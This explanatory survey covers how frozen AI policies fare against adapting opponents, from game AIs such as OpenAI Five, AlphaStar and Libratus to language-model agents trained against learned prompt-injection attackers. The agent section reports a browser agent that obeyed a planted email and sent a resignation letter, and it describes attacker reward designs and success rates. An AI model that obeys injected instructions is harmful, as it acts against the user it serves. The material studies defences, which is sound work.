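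In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days. The company already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot, and it wanted to find out how vulnerable the new system was to them (OpenAI, 2019).

OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before the main game had begun. Excluding those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

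WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI switched off learning during the trial, so teams could repeat whatever had worked. The article incorrectly gives the number of winning teams as 42, which is the number of games that 29 teams won. But nothing in Berner and colleagues' account suggests that the system adapted to its human opponents.

According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, OpenAI Five played 459 games before its first loss. Players spent an average of two and a half hours playing against it, although one spent nearly 30. One team won ten games in a row. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win its next ten games only about once in a thousand tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

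According to ONE Esports, that team avoided group fights and attacked buildings in separate parts of the map. The players killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they could reach the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage without enemy creeps nearby. They also used invisibility to escape and to attack buildings by surprise. Once OpenAI Five's main building was exposed, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for the purpose, and OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

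OpenAI Five may have had too little practice against this style in self-play. Berner and colleagues say that it relied heavily on large group battles, so copies of it would seldom have spent a whole game avoiding them.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots, even though players had worked together to catalogue weaknesses. The winning team's strategy still needed five people who could coordinate well. Brockman acknowledged that more training would not fix the weakness in the system's hand-written parts, including its rules for buying items, but he thought the system could learn to deal with invisibility.

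Such a strategy, like a rare exploiter in a league, barely affects the average win rate while few opponents use it. Suppose a frozen policy wins 99.5% of ordinary games but only 10% of games against one strategy. It still wins 99.4% overall if opponents use that strategy in one game in a thousand, but only about 55% if they use it in half their games.

A later experiment showed more directly that OpenAI Five's public record is a poor measure of how it would do against the best possible opponent. OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game and training code. Rerun took about a fifth as much computation to train as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of games against it. By the same calculation as for the Street Fighter agents, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.48 in win probability. Rerun had also learned by self-play and was not trained specifically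 to exploit OpenAI Five.

### AlphaStar under anonymous accounts

AlphaStar had trained in a league with exploiters, which should have better prepared it for unusual strategies. But in its main public test, people had almost no chance to look for a strategy that worked repeatedly.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the final AlphaStar agents in 30 games for each of StarCraft's three races on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The agents earned ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all at Grandmaster level. The service assigned the opponents, and the agents played under anonymous names, so a player who lost could not simply ask for a rematch.

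The researchers had stopped an earlier test of agents from midway through training because the agents lost their anonymity after 50 games. Their rating was still rising at the time. In the final test, the researchers spread the games over several accounts, partly to keep the agents anonymous.

These precautions suited the test, which was meant to estimate AlphaStar's strength under roughly constant conditions, not its resistance to repeated play. If opponents could recognise AlphaStar and share counter-strategies, its rating might fall even though its policy had not changed.

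In an earlier series, in December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that the two players met 11 different agents in total, including one in a later game. They knew they were playing an AI system but could not practise against one fixed policy, so the series does not show how such a policy fares against humans who can.

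MaNa won that later game, broadcast live in January 2019, by exploiting an obvious failure in how the agent managed its units. Unlike the agents that beat MaNa in December, this new agent had to move a camera to see different parts of the map, and it had trained for only half as long. Korzekwa suspects that these two differences mattered more than anything MaNa had learned from the earlier games.

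### Players who knew their opponent

Visitors to BlizzCon, a convention held by StarCraft's publisher, could knowingly play AlphaStar in November 2019. Mamiit's *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* confirms that they could play it on public computers but gives no results.

The available results come from forum comments on *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*. One commenter reports that AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, four games to one. In the game it lost, it kept building units suited to stopping an early attack, even after Serral's stronger late-game army had begun to defeat them. Another commenter says a streamer at the same event won seven of ten games and had largely worked out how AlphaStar played by the end.

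If these reports are right, the streamer did much better than the world champion, perhaps because beating AlphaStar required different skills than beating people. But ten games is a small sample, and people are more likely to discuss a surprising success than an ordinary loss. Better evidence comes from ROA-Star, the modified league described earlier, whose win rate against three professionals fell as they learned how it played.

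An agent can still win most of its games against people who have practised against it. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The agent learned by self-play, without a league. It won 199 of 269 games against the two highest-ranked human players, who both knew they were facing a bot.

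One of the two played it 230 times and won 58 games (25%). The other won 12 of 39 (31%). The first player had far more practice than most teams had against OpenAI Five, but did not find a strategy that won most of the time. Straka does not report whether that player improved. Both players met the agent in ordinary rated games, where they had less reason to experiment than people whose only aim was to find its weaknesses.

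### Libratus and its overnight repairs

The poker program Libratus faced much more persistent opponents. In January 2017, four professionals played it at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em for 20 days. They shared a $200,000 prize fund, and most of the money depended on how well each did against Libratus compared with the others.

In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm explain that Libratus started with a strategy calculated in advance for a simplified version of the game that included only some of the possible bet sizes. Early in a hand, Libratus usually treated any other bet as if it were a nearby size from the simplified game.

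This rounding can create a weakness. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and an opponent bets 150, but the program treats the bet as 100. To stop an opponent from profiting by bluffing, the program should call a bet of 100 half the time and a bet of 150 only 40% of the time. If it calls the larger bet half the time, an opponent with a certain winner earns an average of 75 extra chips from the bet instead of 60. The opponent can then bet 150 with strong hands and stop bluffing at that size.

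Later in the hand, Libratus avoided most of this problem by calculating a new strategy for the situation it had reached, including the exact bet. In a small test game with one bet size missing from the prepared strategy, rounding that bet to a prepared size left an exploitability of 1.465 big blinds per hand. Calculating a new response reduced it to 0.119.

For the first betting round, Libratus had a separate program that made repairs overnight:

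1. It recorded which bet sizes the four professionals used most often during the day.
2. It chose about three of them, favouring common sizes that were far from any size in the prepared strategy.
3. It calculated an approximate equilibrium strategy for the play that followed each one.
4. In the morning, it added the calculations that had become accurate enough.

The available computers could handle about three new bet sizes every 24 hours, so Libratus could add fewer than 60 during the whole match. The professionals' own search for weaknesses guided where Libratus used this limited computation.

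For most repairs, Libratus used the professionals' bets only to decide which situations to study, then looked for strategies that would work against anyone. A program that instead exploits its opponent's habits, for example by folding more often because the opponent rarely bluffs, becomes vulnerable if the opponent starts bluffing. Some of Libratus's repairs were riskier because they assumed the opponent would always choose the new bet size, so it used them only against players who chose that size most of the time.

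Libratus beat four professional poker players by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands, finishing ahead of each of them even though they had twenty days to practice against it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* puts its final lead at $1,766,250 in chips.

### How much the repairs explain

The contrast with the Dota 2 systems suggests that repairs help against persistent opponents, but it does not show how much they contributed to Libratus's result, because nobody played the same match against a frozen copy of Libratus.

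Much of Libratus's strength did not depend on the repairs. Brown and Sandholm tested it against Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading poker program. The prepared strategy alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. When Libratus also recalculated its strategy during hands, as a frozen policy can, it won by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28.

The developers had also designed Libratus for opponents who would adapt. Removing low-probability actions from its prepared strategy improved its result against Baby Tartanian8 from a loss of 8 to a win of 18, although the margins of error overlap. But removing them also made the program more predictable and therefore more exploitable, so Libratus did not use this technique in the last two betting rounds and used a more robust version in the first two. It also randomly varied its bet sizes by up to 8%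 between hands, so the professionals had to keep working out new responses.

The games also differed. Libratus could approximate an equilibrium for two-player poker, whereas nobody can compute one for five-a-side Dota 2. Luck also makes a weakness harder to find in poker. A Dota 2 team can see within an hour whether a new strategy has won, but a poker player may need thousands of hands to tell whether a bet size is profitable or the cards were just good.

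None of these public tests isolated the effect of the repairs. To do that, developers would have to enter two copies of the same system, freeze one and repair the other, and give equally skilled and motivated people the same amount of practice against each.

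## Training language-model agents against learned attackers

An attacker can hide instructions in the emails or web pages that a language-model agent reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's own tests. A user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent read a planted email, followed the instructions in it and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

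An agent's weights don't change between releases, so anyone who can add text to its input can practise attacking a fixed policy. Researchers have therefore trained agents against other language models that learn to write hostile text.

### The players and their rewards

The agent is the defender, and the attacker is usually a second language model that writes the injected text. Each game is one task, such as booking a flight. The attack success rate is the share of games in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

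Researchers also reward the agent for finishing legitimate work, because an agent that declined every task would have zero exploitability but be useless. The table shows how three systems score an agent that is doing a legitimate task under attack. ARLAS, introduced in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), trains agents that use web pages. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) train agents that use a wider range of tools.

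| Result | ARLAS | AgentSafeEvo | PIPETTE (reward for the outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, task finished | +1 | +2 | 1 |
| Attack fails, task unfinished | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack succeeds | −1 | 0 if the agent also finishes the task, −2 if not | 0 |

The ARLAS reward penalizes the agent no more for leaking a password than for failing to book the flight. A developer who considers a leak much worse would have to change the reward values.

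Wang, Li and colleagues' game isn't zero-sum, although they call it that. The attacker also loses a point when the task fails, so both sides can lose at once and the minimax guarantee doesn't apply. An attacker with this reward gains nothing by just stopping the agent from working, so training gives the agent little practice against that kind of sabotage. In AgentSafeEvo, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward, so the rewards are zero-sum. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* treats the two sides' interests as only partly opposed.

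Refusing is less of a problem in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains models against jailbreaks and proves a guarantee for this case. If a safe refusal is available for every prompt, and the defender gives a best response to each prompt separately, then every response it uses must score at least as well as the refusal and is therefore safe.

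An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires less, because the defender only has to respond well to the prompts the attacker sends. A frozen model also needs to handle prompts that its training attacker never sent. Training doesn't ensure this, since the defender is trained only on that attacker's prompts.

### One round of training

ARLAS trains its two models as follows:

1. Larger models play both roles in 10,000 practice games. The attacker and the agent learn to imitate the successful ones, because at first they win too rarely to learn much by trial and error.
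2. The program gives the agent a web task and some invented personal details, such as a password.
3. At each step, the attacker reads the page and writes an injection. The program inserts it at a random line, and the agent chooses an action.
4. The game ends when the agent leaks any of the personal details, finishes the task or fails. The limit is five steps.
5. After 16 games on the same task, the program compares the results. It makes each model more likely to repeat what it did in its better games and less likely to repeat what it did in its worse ones.
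6. The program saves a copy of the attacker and starts the next round.

Step 5 uses an algorithm called GRPO, which gives every action in a game the weight

(reward − average reward for the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If the agent finishes 12 of the 16 games, scoring +1 in each, and scores −1 in the other four, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Actions in the successful games then get a weight of +0.58, and those in the other games get −1.73. If all 16 games end the same way, the standard deviation is zero and the games provide no training signal. An attacker that never wins therefore stops improving, much as AlphaStar's exploiters learned little when they lost nearly every game. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses this by first training the attacker on a graded series of tasks, so that the defender does not dominate.

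### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

Training an attacker once, freezing it and then training only the defender takes the least compute. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared this with letting the attacker learn too. Their attacker writes the whole task, including the user's request, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the results the tools return. Both sides started from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The first two columns of results give attack success rates on two fixed collections of attacks, and the last gives accuracy on ordinary planning tasks.

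| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | MCP Security Bench | Planning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 60.4% | 30.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| Attacker learns too | 22.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% |
| Attacker learns too, with weighted tasks | 17.8% | 31.3% | 43.7% |

Training against the fixed attacker accounts for more than half of the total reduction on both benchmarks. It accounts for nearly all of the reduction on a third benchmark, AgentDojo, where the success rate fell from 22.2% to 6.7% with a fixed attacker and to 6.2% with the full method. The fixed attacker kept writing new tasks throughout training, so the full method's additional gains come from changes in how the attacker writes tasks.

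The weighting in the last row gives more influence to tasks on which the defender's results vary. If an attack succeeds every time, the attacker earns a high reward, but the defender has no better attempt to learn from. AlphaStar's variance weighting favours evenly matched opponents for a similar reason. The task weighting may also discourage the attacker from writing tasks that nobody could finish.

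MAGIC's results are less favourable to a learning attacker. MAGIC trains the defender while the attacker is frozen, then trains the attacker while the defender is frozen. In Wen and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-7B, disguised harmful requests from one test set succeeded 70.1% of the time before training, 12.7% after training against a permanently frozen attacker and 19.8% after the full method. But the model trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in another test, compared with 94.5% for the full method. In this experiment, the learning attacker mainly helped by reducing needless refusals.

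ARLAS also keeps old attackers to prevent cycling. The agent trains against attackers drawn with equal probability from all saved copies, as in fictitious play, while the attacker trains only against the latest agent, like AlphaStar's main exploiters.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 12B on web tasks that neither side had trained on. The final attacker succeeded 55% of the time against the untrained agent, 41% against an agent that had trained only with the latest attacker and 34% against a third agent that had trained with all the saved copies. Without an attack, this third agent finished 56% of tasks, up from 38% before training. An agent trained without an attacker finished 59%, so this improvement did not come from the attacks.

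The benefit of the saved copies was less clear elsewhere. On AgentDojo, the full method reduced attack success only from 6.3% to 5.4%. SPAG, an older method adapted for the comparison and trained without a population, also reached 5.4%. With a different model, Qwen3 14B, ARLAS's final attacker beat the final agent 17% of the time and the untrained agent only 12%.

ARLAS's saved attackers are all checkpoints of a single model, so its population has the same limitation as the single line of attackers used to harden KataGo.

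### Successful attacks can all be alike

He and colleagues tested whether an attacker that wins more often is also a better training opponent. They ran two existing methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a frozen agent. They collected every successful attack, trained new defenders on each collection, and then tested each defender against three unfamiliar attacks. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B when the defender, like the attacker, was trained with reinforcement learning.

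| Attacker | Training tasks on which it succeeded | Attacks collected | Highest success rate of an unfamiliar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| PIPETTE's attacker | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% |

PISmith succeeded on twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer but produced a weaker defender. The same happened in two of the other three combinations of model and training method. The researchers suspect that both older attackers kept reusing a few strategies in different words. Both attack methods reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so an attacker can earn the reward by rephrasing an attack or adding irrelevant text.

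PIPETTE tries to reward new strategies instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent, and the program condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of common strategies. The extra reward for a new attack is

success × (1 − how fully the dictionary explains it),

where success is 1 or 0 and the explanation score runs from 0 to 1. A successful attack that the dictionary explains at 0.9 earns 0.1, and one that it explains at 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. The program updates the dictionary during training but keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't collect the reward again by going back to an earlier strategy.

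The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the three collections also differ in size and in how the researchers sampled from them. A language model produced the explanation scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgements.

Varied attacks alone also weren't enough to preserve the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. When defenders based on Llama 3.1 8B learned from PIPETTE's attacks by imitating safe behaviour, the share of ordinary tasks they finished fell from 40.2% to 29.9%. PIPETTE therefore rewards each word that the agent would be more likely to produce if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it. With this and a reward for reasoning about whether each action serves the user's request, the defenders finished 41.2% of ordinary tasks.

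### Searching for attacks instead of training an attacker

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, avoid training an attacker. They argue that updating one alongside the defender costs too much for almost anyone outside the leading AI companies, although MAGIC and AgentSafeEvo did this with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

For each training example, an existing language model proposes eight injections. The current version of the defender responds to them, and another model scores how far each response went towards the attacker's goal. The program keeps the best injection, and after 30 such rounds (240 attempts), the defender trains on the best one found. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs.

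Each search targets the latest defender, so it resembles a best response computed separately for each example. The search doesn't keep a population, so old attacks return only if it finds them again.

SecPO also changes what the defender learns from each attack. Defences of this type commonly use a training rule called DPO, which raises the probability of a good response relative to a bad one while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. But the original model often obeys injections, so staying close to it on a poisoned input preserves part of the weakness. SecPO compares the defender with the original model's behaviour on the same input *without* the injection. The training loss is −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and

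m = β × log[π(good | poisoned) / π₀(good | clean)] − β × log[π(bad | poisoned) / π₀(bad | clean)].

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and β is a constant the researchers set to 0.1. DPO uses "poisoned" in all four places.

The change gives larger updates to examples where the injection had more effect on the original model. Suppose an injection raised the log-odds of the bad response by 20. At the start of training, SecPO's update is 2/(1 + e^(−0.1 × 20)) ≈ 1.8 times as large as DPO's. If the injection made no difference, the two updates are the same.

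The researchers also used the attacks they had found against Llama to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without searching for new ones. The training took seven hours on eight chips. A developer may therefore be able to reuse another model's training opponents, at least as a starting point.

### Testing the finished defenders

Of these five systems, only SecPO faced a new attacker model that the researchers had trained against the finished defender.

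| System | Attacks on the finished defender | New attacker trained against it? |
|---|---|---|
| ARLAS | Attackers saved from training runs, and a fixed benchmark | No |
| AgentSafeEvo | Attackers saved from its own training, and fixed benchmarks | No |
| MAGIC | Fixed benchmarks, automated searches and conversations over several turns | No |
| PIPETTE | Fixed benchmarks and two automated searches | No |
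| SecPO | Fixed benchmarks, two automated searches and a trained attacker | Yes |

Chen and colleagues compared SecPO with an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, which trains on simple prewritten injections. They used PISmith to train a separate attacker against each finished model. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on single requests that come with untrusted text.

| Attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
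|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten injections | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Genetic search, 800 attempts | 100% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| Tree search, 800 attempts | 100% | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| Newly trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |

Meta-SecAlign and SecPO look equally good on prewritten injections. The new attacker succeeds almost every time against Meta-SecAlign, which makes its low success rate against SecPO more informative.

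That rate is still only a lower bound on how often an attacker could succeed. Each new attacker had 4 billion parameters and trained on 100 examples. Against the 27-billion-parameter model, the new attacker succeeded 1.8% of the time and genetic search succeeded 13.3% of the time, so a stronger attack was clearly available. For tasks in which an agent takes several steps, the researchers used genetic search instead of training an attacker. It succeeded in 8.8% of 80 AgentDojo cases, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

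He and colleagues report similarly low figures for PIPETTE. Genetic search succeeded in 2.5% to 10% of cases on three hardened models, down from 17.5% to 92.5% before hardening. But there were only 40 cases, so 2.5% is a single success. Tree search never succeeded against the hardened Llama model, but zero successes in 40 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

The searches were also fairly weak, with a 4-billion-parameter model writing the attacks and about 250 attempts per case. In the same test, genetic search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign's version of Llama 3.1 8B only 12.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues reached 89.1%, but with more attempts, a stronger attacking model and a different set of tasks. PIPETTE might look much less secure against that kind of search.

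PIPETTE's attacker trained only against the original, unhardened agent. He et al. acknowledge that a single pass can't find weaknesses that appear only in the hardened agent. They also suspect that an attacker starting from scratch against the hardened agent would win too rarely to learn, in which case a second round would need a better starting point.

Results for the other systems show that fixed benchmarks can miss many weaknesses. MAGIC reduced the success rate of disguised requests in one benchmark from 36.5% to 2.3%. An automated attacker that could adjust its requests over several turns and try ten strategies still succeeded for 85.4% of harmful goals, down from 94.9%. During training, MAGIC's own attacker had gradually stopped finding better attacks, which Wen and colleagues took as a sign that the game was approaching equilibrium. As with AlphaStar's main exploiters, the attacker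 may instead have exhausted the attacks it could find while the defender still had weaknesses.

AgentSafeEvo's last training attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model and 49.8% against the finished defender, on 100 starting scenarios that neither had trained on. This attacker could write the user's request as well as the tool results, so it had more power than someone who can only plant text on a website. Still, the defender had already trained against this attacker, and one that kept learning after the defender was frozen might have succeeded more often.

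### How OpenAI and Google harden deployed agents

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that finds prompt injections that work against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker can test a draft attack in a simulator, see the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outside users, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers. The company says its attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps, and that it has found strategies that did not appear in human testing or outside reports.

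OpenAI says it "continuously" trains updated agents against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that currently succeed. In December 2025 it announced that it had retrained the agent in response to a newly discovered class of attacks and had already released the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses the findings to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and it adds techniques seen in real attacks to the process.

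OpenAI gives no fixed interval for retraining and no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how long a typical weakness goes unfixed or how much each round of training helps. The company expects attackers to keep adapting and thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Google describes a similar process for Gemini. It built an automated system to probe the model's defences because finding weaknesses by hand was too slow (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes adaptive attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions of the model. SecurityWeek reports that Google DeepMind then fine-tunes Gemini to ignore the attacks it has found, and that this made Gemini 2.5 more resistant than earlier versions. In these accounts, the improvements arrive in new versions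 of the model.

Gavish (2026), who works on Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers can't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on, because agents are becoming more automated and read a wide range of content.

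## What a frozen policy can guarantee and what updating adds

OpenAI and Google keep retraining their agents because attackers keep finding injections that work. In some games developers would never need to do this. By the minimax theorem, freezing a policy costs nothing in the worst case if four conditions hold:

1. The game has two players, and whatever one gains the other loses.
2. Training has reached an equilibrium policy.
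3. The deployed game has the same rules, actions and payoffs as the training game.
4. Opponents cannot predict the policy's random draws.

If training stops at an exploitability of ε, the policy still earns at least the value of the game minus ε on average, however long its opponents study it. No policy can guarantee more than the value, so updating can raise the guaranteed payoff by at most ε per game. For the poker program Cepheus, this limit is about a thousandth of a big blind per hand. For the league-trained Street Fighter agents, ε was at least 0.44 in win probability, out of a possible 0.5, so updating could raise the guaranteed payoff by much more.

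Updating can increase winnings against weak opponents even when ε is zero. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) scripted 24 flawed opponents for Leduc hold'em. A best response to each would have earned an average of 1.17 chips per hand above the value of the game.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

If training misses a weakness, the policy is not at equilibrium. KataGo's hardened networks had many such weaknesses. Adding exploiters can help with this failure, but not with the failures described below.

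With more than two players, an equilibrium policy can lose heavily to opponents who are playing a different equilibrium. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1 point, and if all three match, nobody pays. Everyone flipping a fair coin is an equilibrium, and so is everyone showing heads. A frozen coin-flipper who joins two players who always show heads will differ from them in half the games and lose 1 point per game on average. A player who could update would start showing heads and stop losing.

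The usual test would not reveal this problem. A single exploiter can gain nothing against two copies of the coin-flipper, so the policy appears to have zero exploitability. Updating would not help if the two opponents secretly shared one coin flip and both showed the result, because the third player would lose 1 point per game whatever it did.

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) concludes that theory gives no compelling reason to compute one equilibrium and keep playing it in games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers a compromise for these games. It assumes that each opponent will do as much damage as possible with some probability, which the developer must choose, and will otherwise play a best response.

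Shared interests cause a different problem. *Playing is believing*, by Chang and Kaelbling, describes the game Hawk-Dove, in which two hawks get nothing, two doves get 2 points each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 3 while the dove gets 1. Each pairing of a hawk with a dove is an equilibrium. If two developers each freeze a policy that plays hawk, their systems will score zero in every game they play against each other.

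Training against exploiters can make the policy too cautious in this game. An exploiter that earns reward by reducing the policy's score always plays hawk, so the policy learns to play dove, which guarantees 1 point but gives up any chance of 3. A frozen policy that always plays hawk can benefit if its opponent learns, because the opponent will eventually switch to dove. Chang and Kaelbling describe an algorithm called Bully that relies on this. It keeps its strategy fixed and waits for the other player to adjust.

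The deployed game may also differ from the simulator. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so developers solve a smaller version that groups similar hands and similar bet sizes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains that an exact equilibrium of the smaller game is only an approximate one in the full game.

Suppose rock-paper-scissors gains a fourth action, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A policy that plays the three old actions equally often loses an average of 1/3 of a point per game to an opponent who always plays the well. Training more exploiters in the old simulator could not have revealed this weakness, because the policy was unexploitable there.

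Changing how often the policy plays each of the old actions recovers part of the loss. If it plays rock three times in nine, paper four times and scissors twice, no opponent can gain more than 1/9 per game on average. To reduce this to zero, the policy has to add the well and play well, paper and scissors one third of the time each.

### What reweighting can recover

The same limit applies when a developer has several complete policies to choose from. Suppose policy A scores 0.7 on average against opponent X and 0.5 against Y, while policy B scores 0.5 against X and 0.7 against Y. The developer freezes an even mixture, which scores 0.6 against both. After release, somebody trains a new exploiter, Z, against which A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.6.

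| Policy | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Even mixture | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A in one game in seven | 0.529 | 0.671 | 0.529 | 0.529 |

The frozen mixture now earns only 0.35 against Z. A system that plays A in a fraction a of its games earns 0.5 + 0.2a against X and 0.6 − 0.5a against Z. These are equal at a = 1/7, where both are about 0.529. If Z had appeared in training, the developer could have frozen this mixture from the start. A system that changes its weights after each game can earn nearly the same average without having trained against Z, because it shifts towards whichever policy has been scoring better.

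Online reweighting does better than 0.529 against an opponent who never changes. If Z turns up in every game, the system can learn to play B every time and earn 0.6. But an opponent can prevent this by choosing at random before each game, playing X with probability 5/7 and Z with probability 2/7. The two policies then earn

- A: 5/7 × 0.7 + 2/7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.529
- B: 5/7 × 0.5 + 2/7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.529.

Every mixture of A and B scores 0.529 against this opponent. Past games don't help predict the next one, so no rule for changing the weights can do better.

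Only new behaviour can raise that ceiling. A third policy that scored 0.6 against X, Y and Z would guarantee 0.6 against any mixture of them. A policy that could recognize its opponent at the start of a game, then play A against X and B against Y or Z, would guarantee the same score. The original system can't do this because it chooses between A and B before the game begins. Neither guarantee covers an opponent outside the three. If someone trained another exploiter that held both A and B to 0.1, no reweighting of them would score higher than 0.1 against it.

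### Four ways to update

A deployed system can respond to its opponents in four main ways.

| Form of updating | What changes | When it takes effect | Can it add new behaviour after release? | What the developer can test in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory within a game | What the policy has observed | During the game | No, it uses responses learned in training | The complete policy, over full-length games |
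| Choosing among pre-trained policies | The probability of playing each one | After each game | No | Every policy in the set |
| Retraining between releases | The network's weights, offline | At the next release | Yes | Each new version |
| Continual learning | The network's weights, during use | After a few games | Yes | The starting policy and the learning rule |

A policy with memory can adapt during a game even though its weights are frozen. ROA-Star, for example, predicts what its opponent is building out of sight. The memory is normally cleared when the game ends, so an attacker with a trick that works in the opening minutes can repeat it in every new game.

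Retraining can remove a weakness of this kind, but the old version keeps losing until the new one is ready. In the example above, the even mixture scores 0.25 less per game against Z than B would. If attackers play 1,000 such games a day and releases are 30 days apart, the mixture scores 7,500 fewer points than B would between releases. Libratus shortened the delay to a night by calculating its repairs while the professionals slept.

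### Remembering earlier hands

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) tested how much a poker agent with frozen weights can gain from memory. The agent reads a record of every completed hand in a session against the same opponent. One part of the network summarizes each hand, a second part combines the summaries, and the result helps determine the next action. A whole session therefore counts as one game here.

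The agent trained against three groups: a league of its highest-rated past versions, a changing collection of other past versions, and hand-written weak players. These included one that almost always raises and one that almost always folds. The researchers then tested the same trained agent with and without access to its record of earlier hands. The table shows average winnings in big blinds per hand over eight training runs.

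| Game and opponents | With earlier hands | Earlier hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em, opponents used in training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc hold'em, unfamiliar opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn poker, opponents used in training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn poker, unfamiliar opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc hold'em, memory accounted for about half of the agent's winnings, and it helped just as much against unfamiliar players, probably because the agent had learned to recognize broad styles of play. Hiding the record may exaggerate the benefit, because the agent trained with it and had no reason to learn to play well without it. But an agent trained only by league self-play, without a record, also won only about 0.5 per hand.

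None of the test opponents reacted to what the agent did. Even the one that alternated between two styles simply switched every 50 hands. The experiment therefore shows that memory helps against players with steady habits, but it did not test memory against a player who deliberately faked a habit.

Murgoci and colleagues also report that the agent nearly broke even against an equilibrium policy. This is weak evidence of security, since always playing rock also breaks even against the uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors.

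### Selecting from a prepared set

Reweighting needs a way to judge policies that the system rarely plays. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) used a standard method for this on four simulated robots. Each robot had five pre-trained policies and faced attackers that slightly altered what it sensed.

Before each episode, the program draws one policy at random according to the current weights. Afterwards, it divides the reward by the probability of drawing that policy and adds the result to the policy's running total. The division compensates for unlikely policies being drawn less often. Each policy's new weight is proportional to exp(η × its total), where η controls how fast the weights change.

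The method's expected average reward over T episodes falls short of the best possible single policy's by at most

2H × √(K log K / T) + gap.

K is the number of policies in the set, and H is the largest possible reward in an episode. The gap is the largest margin by which a policy outside the set could outscore every policy in it against some attacker. For A and B, with scores between 0 and 1, the first term is about 0.024 after 10,000 games, so the system would average at least 0.505 against any sequence of X, Y and Z, even without knowing in advance that Z existed.

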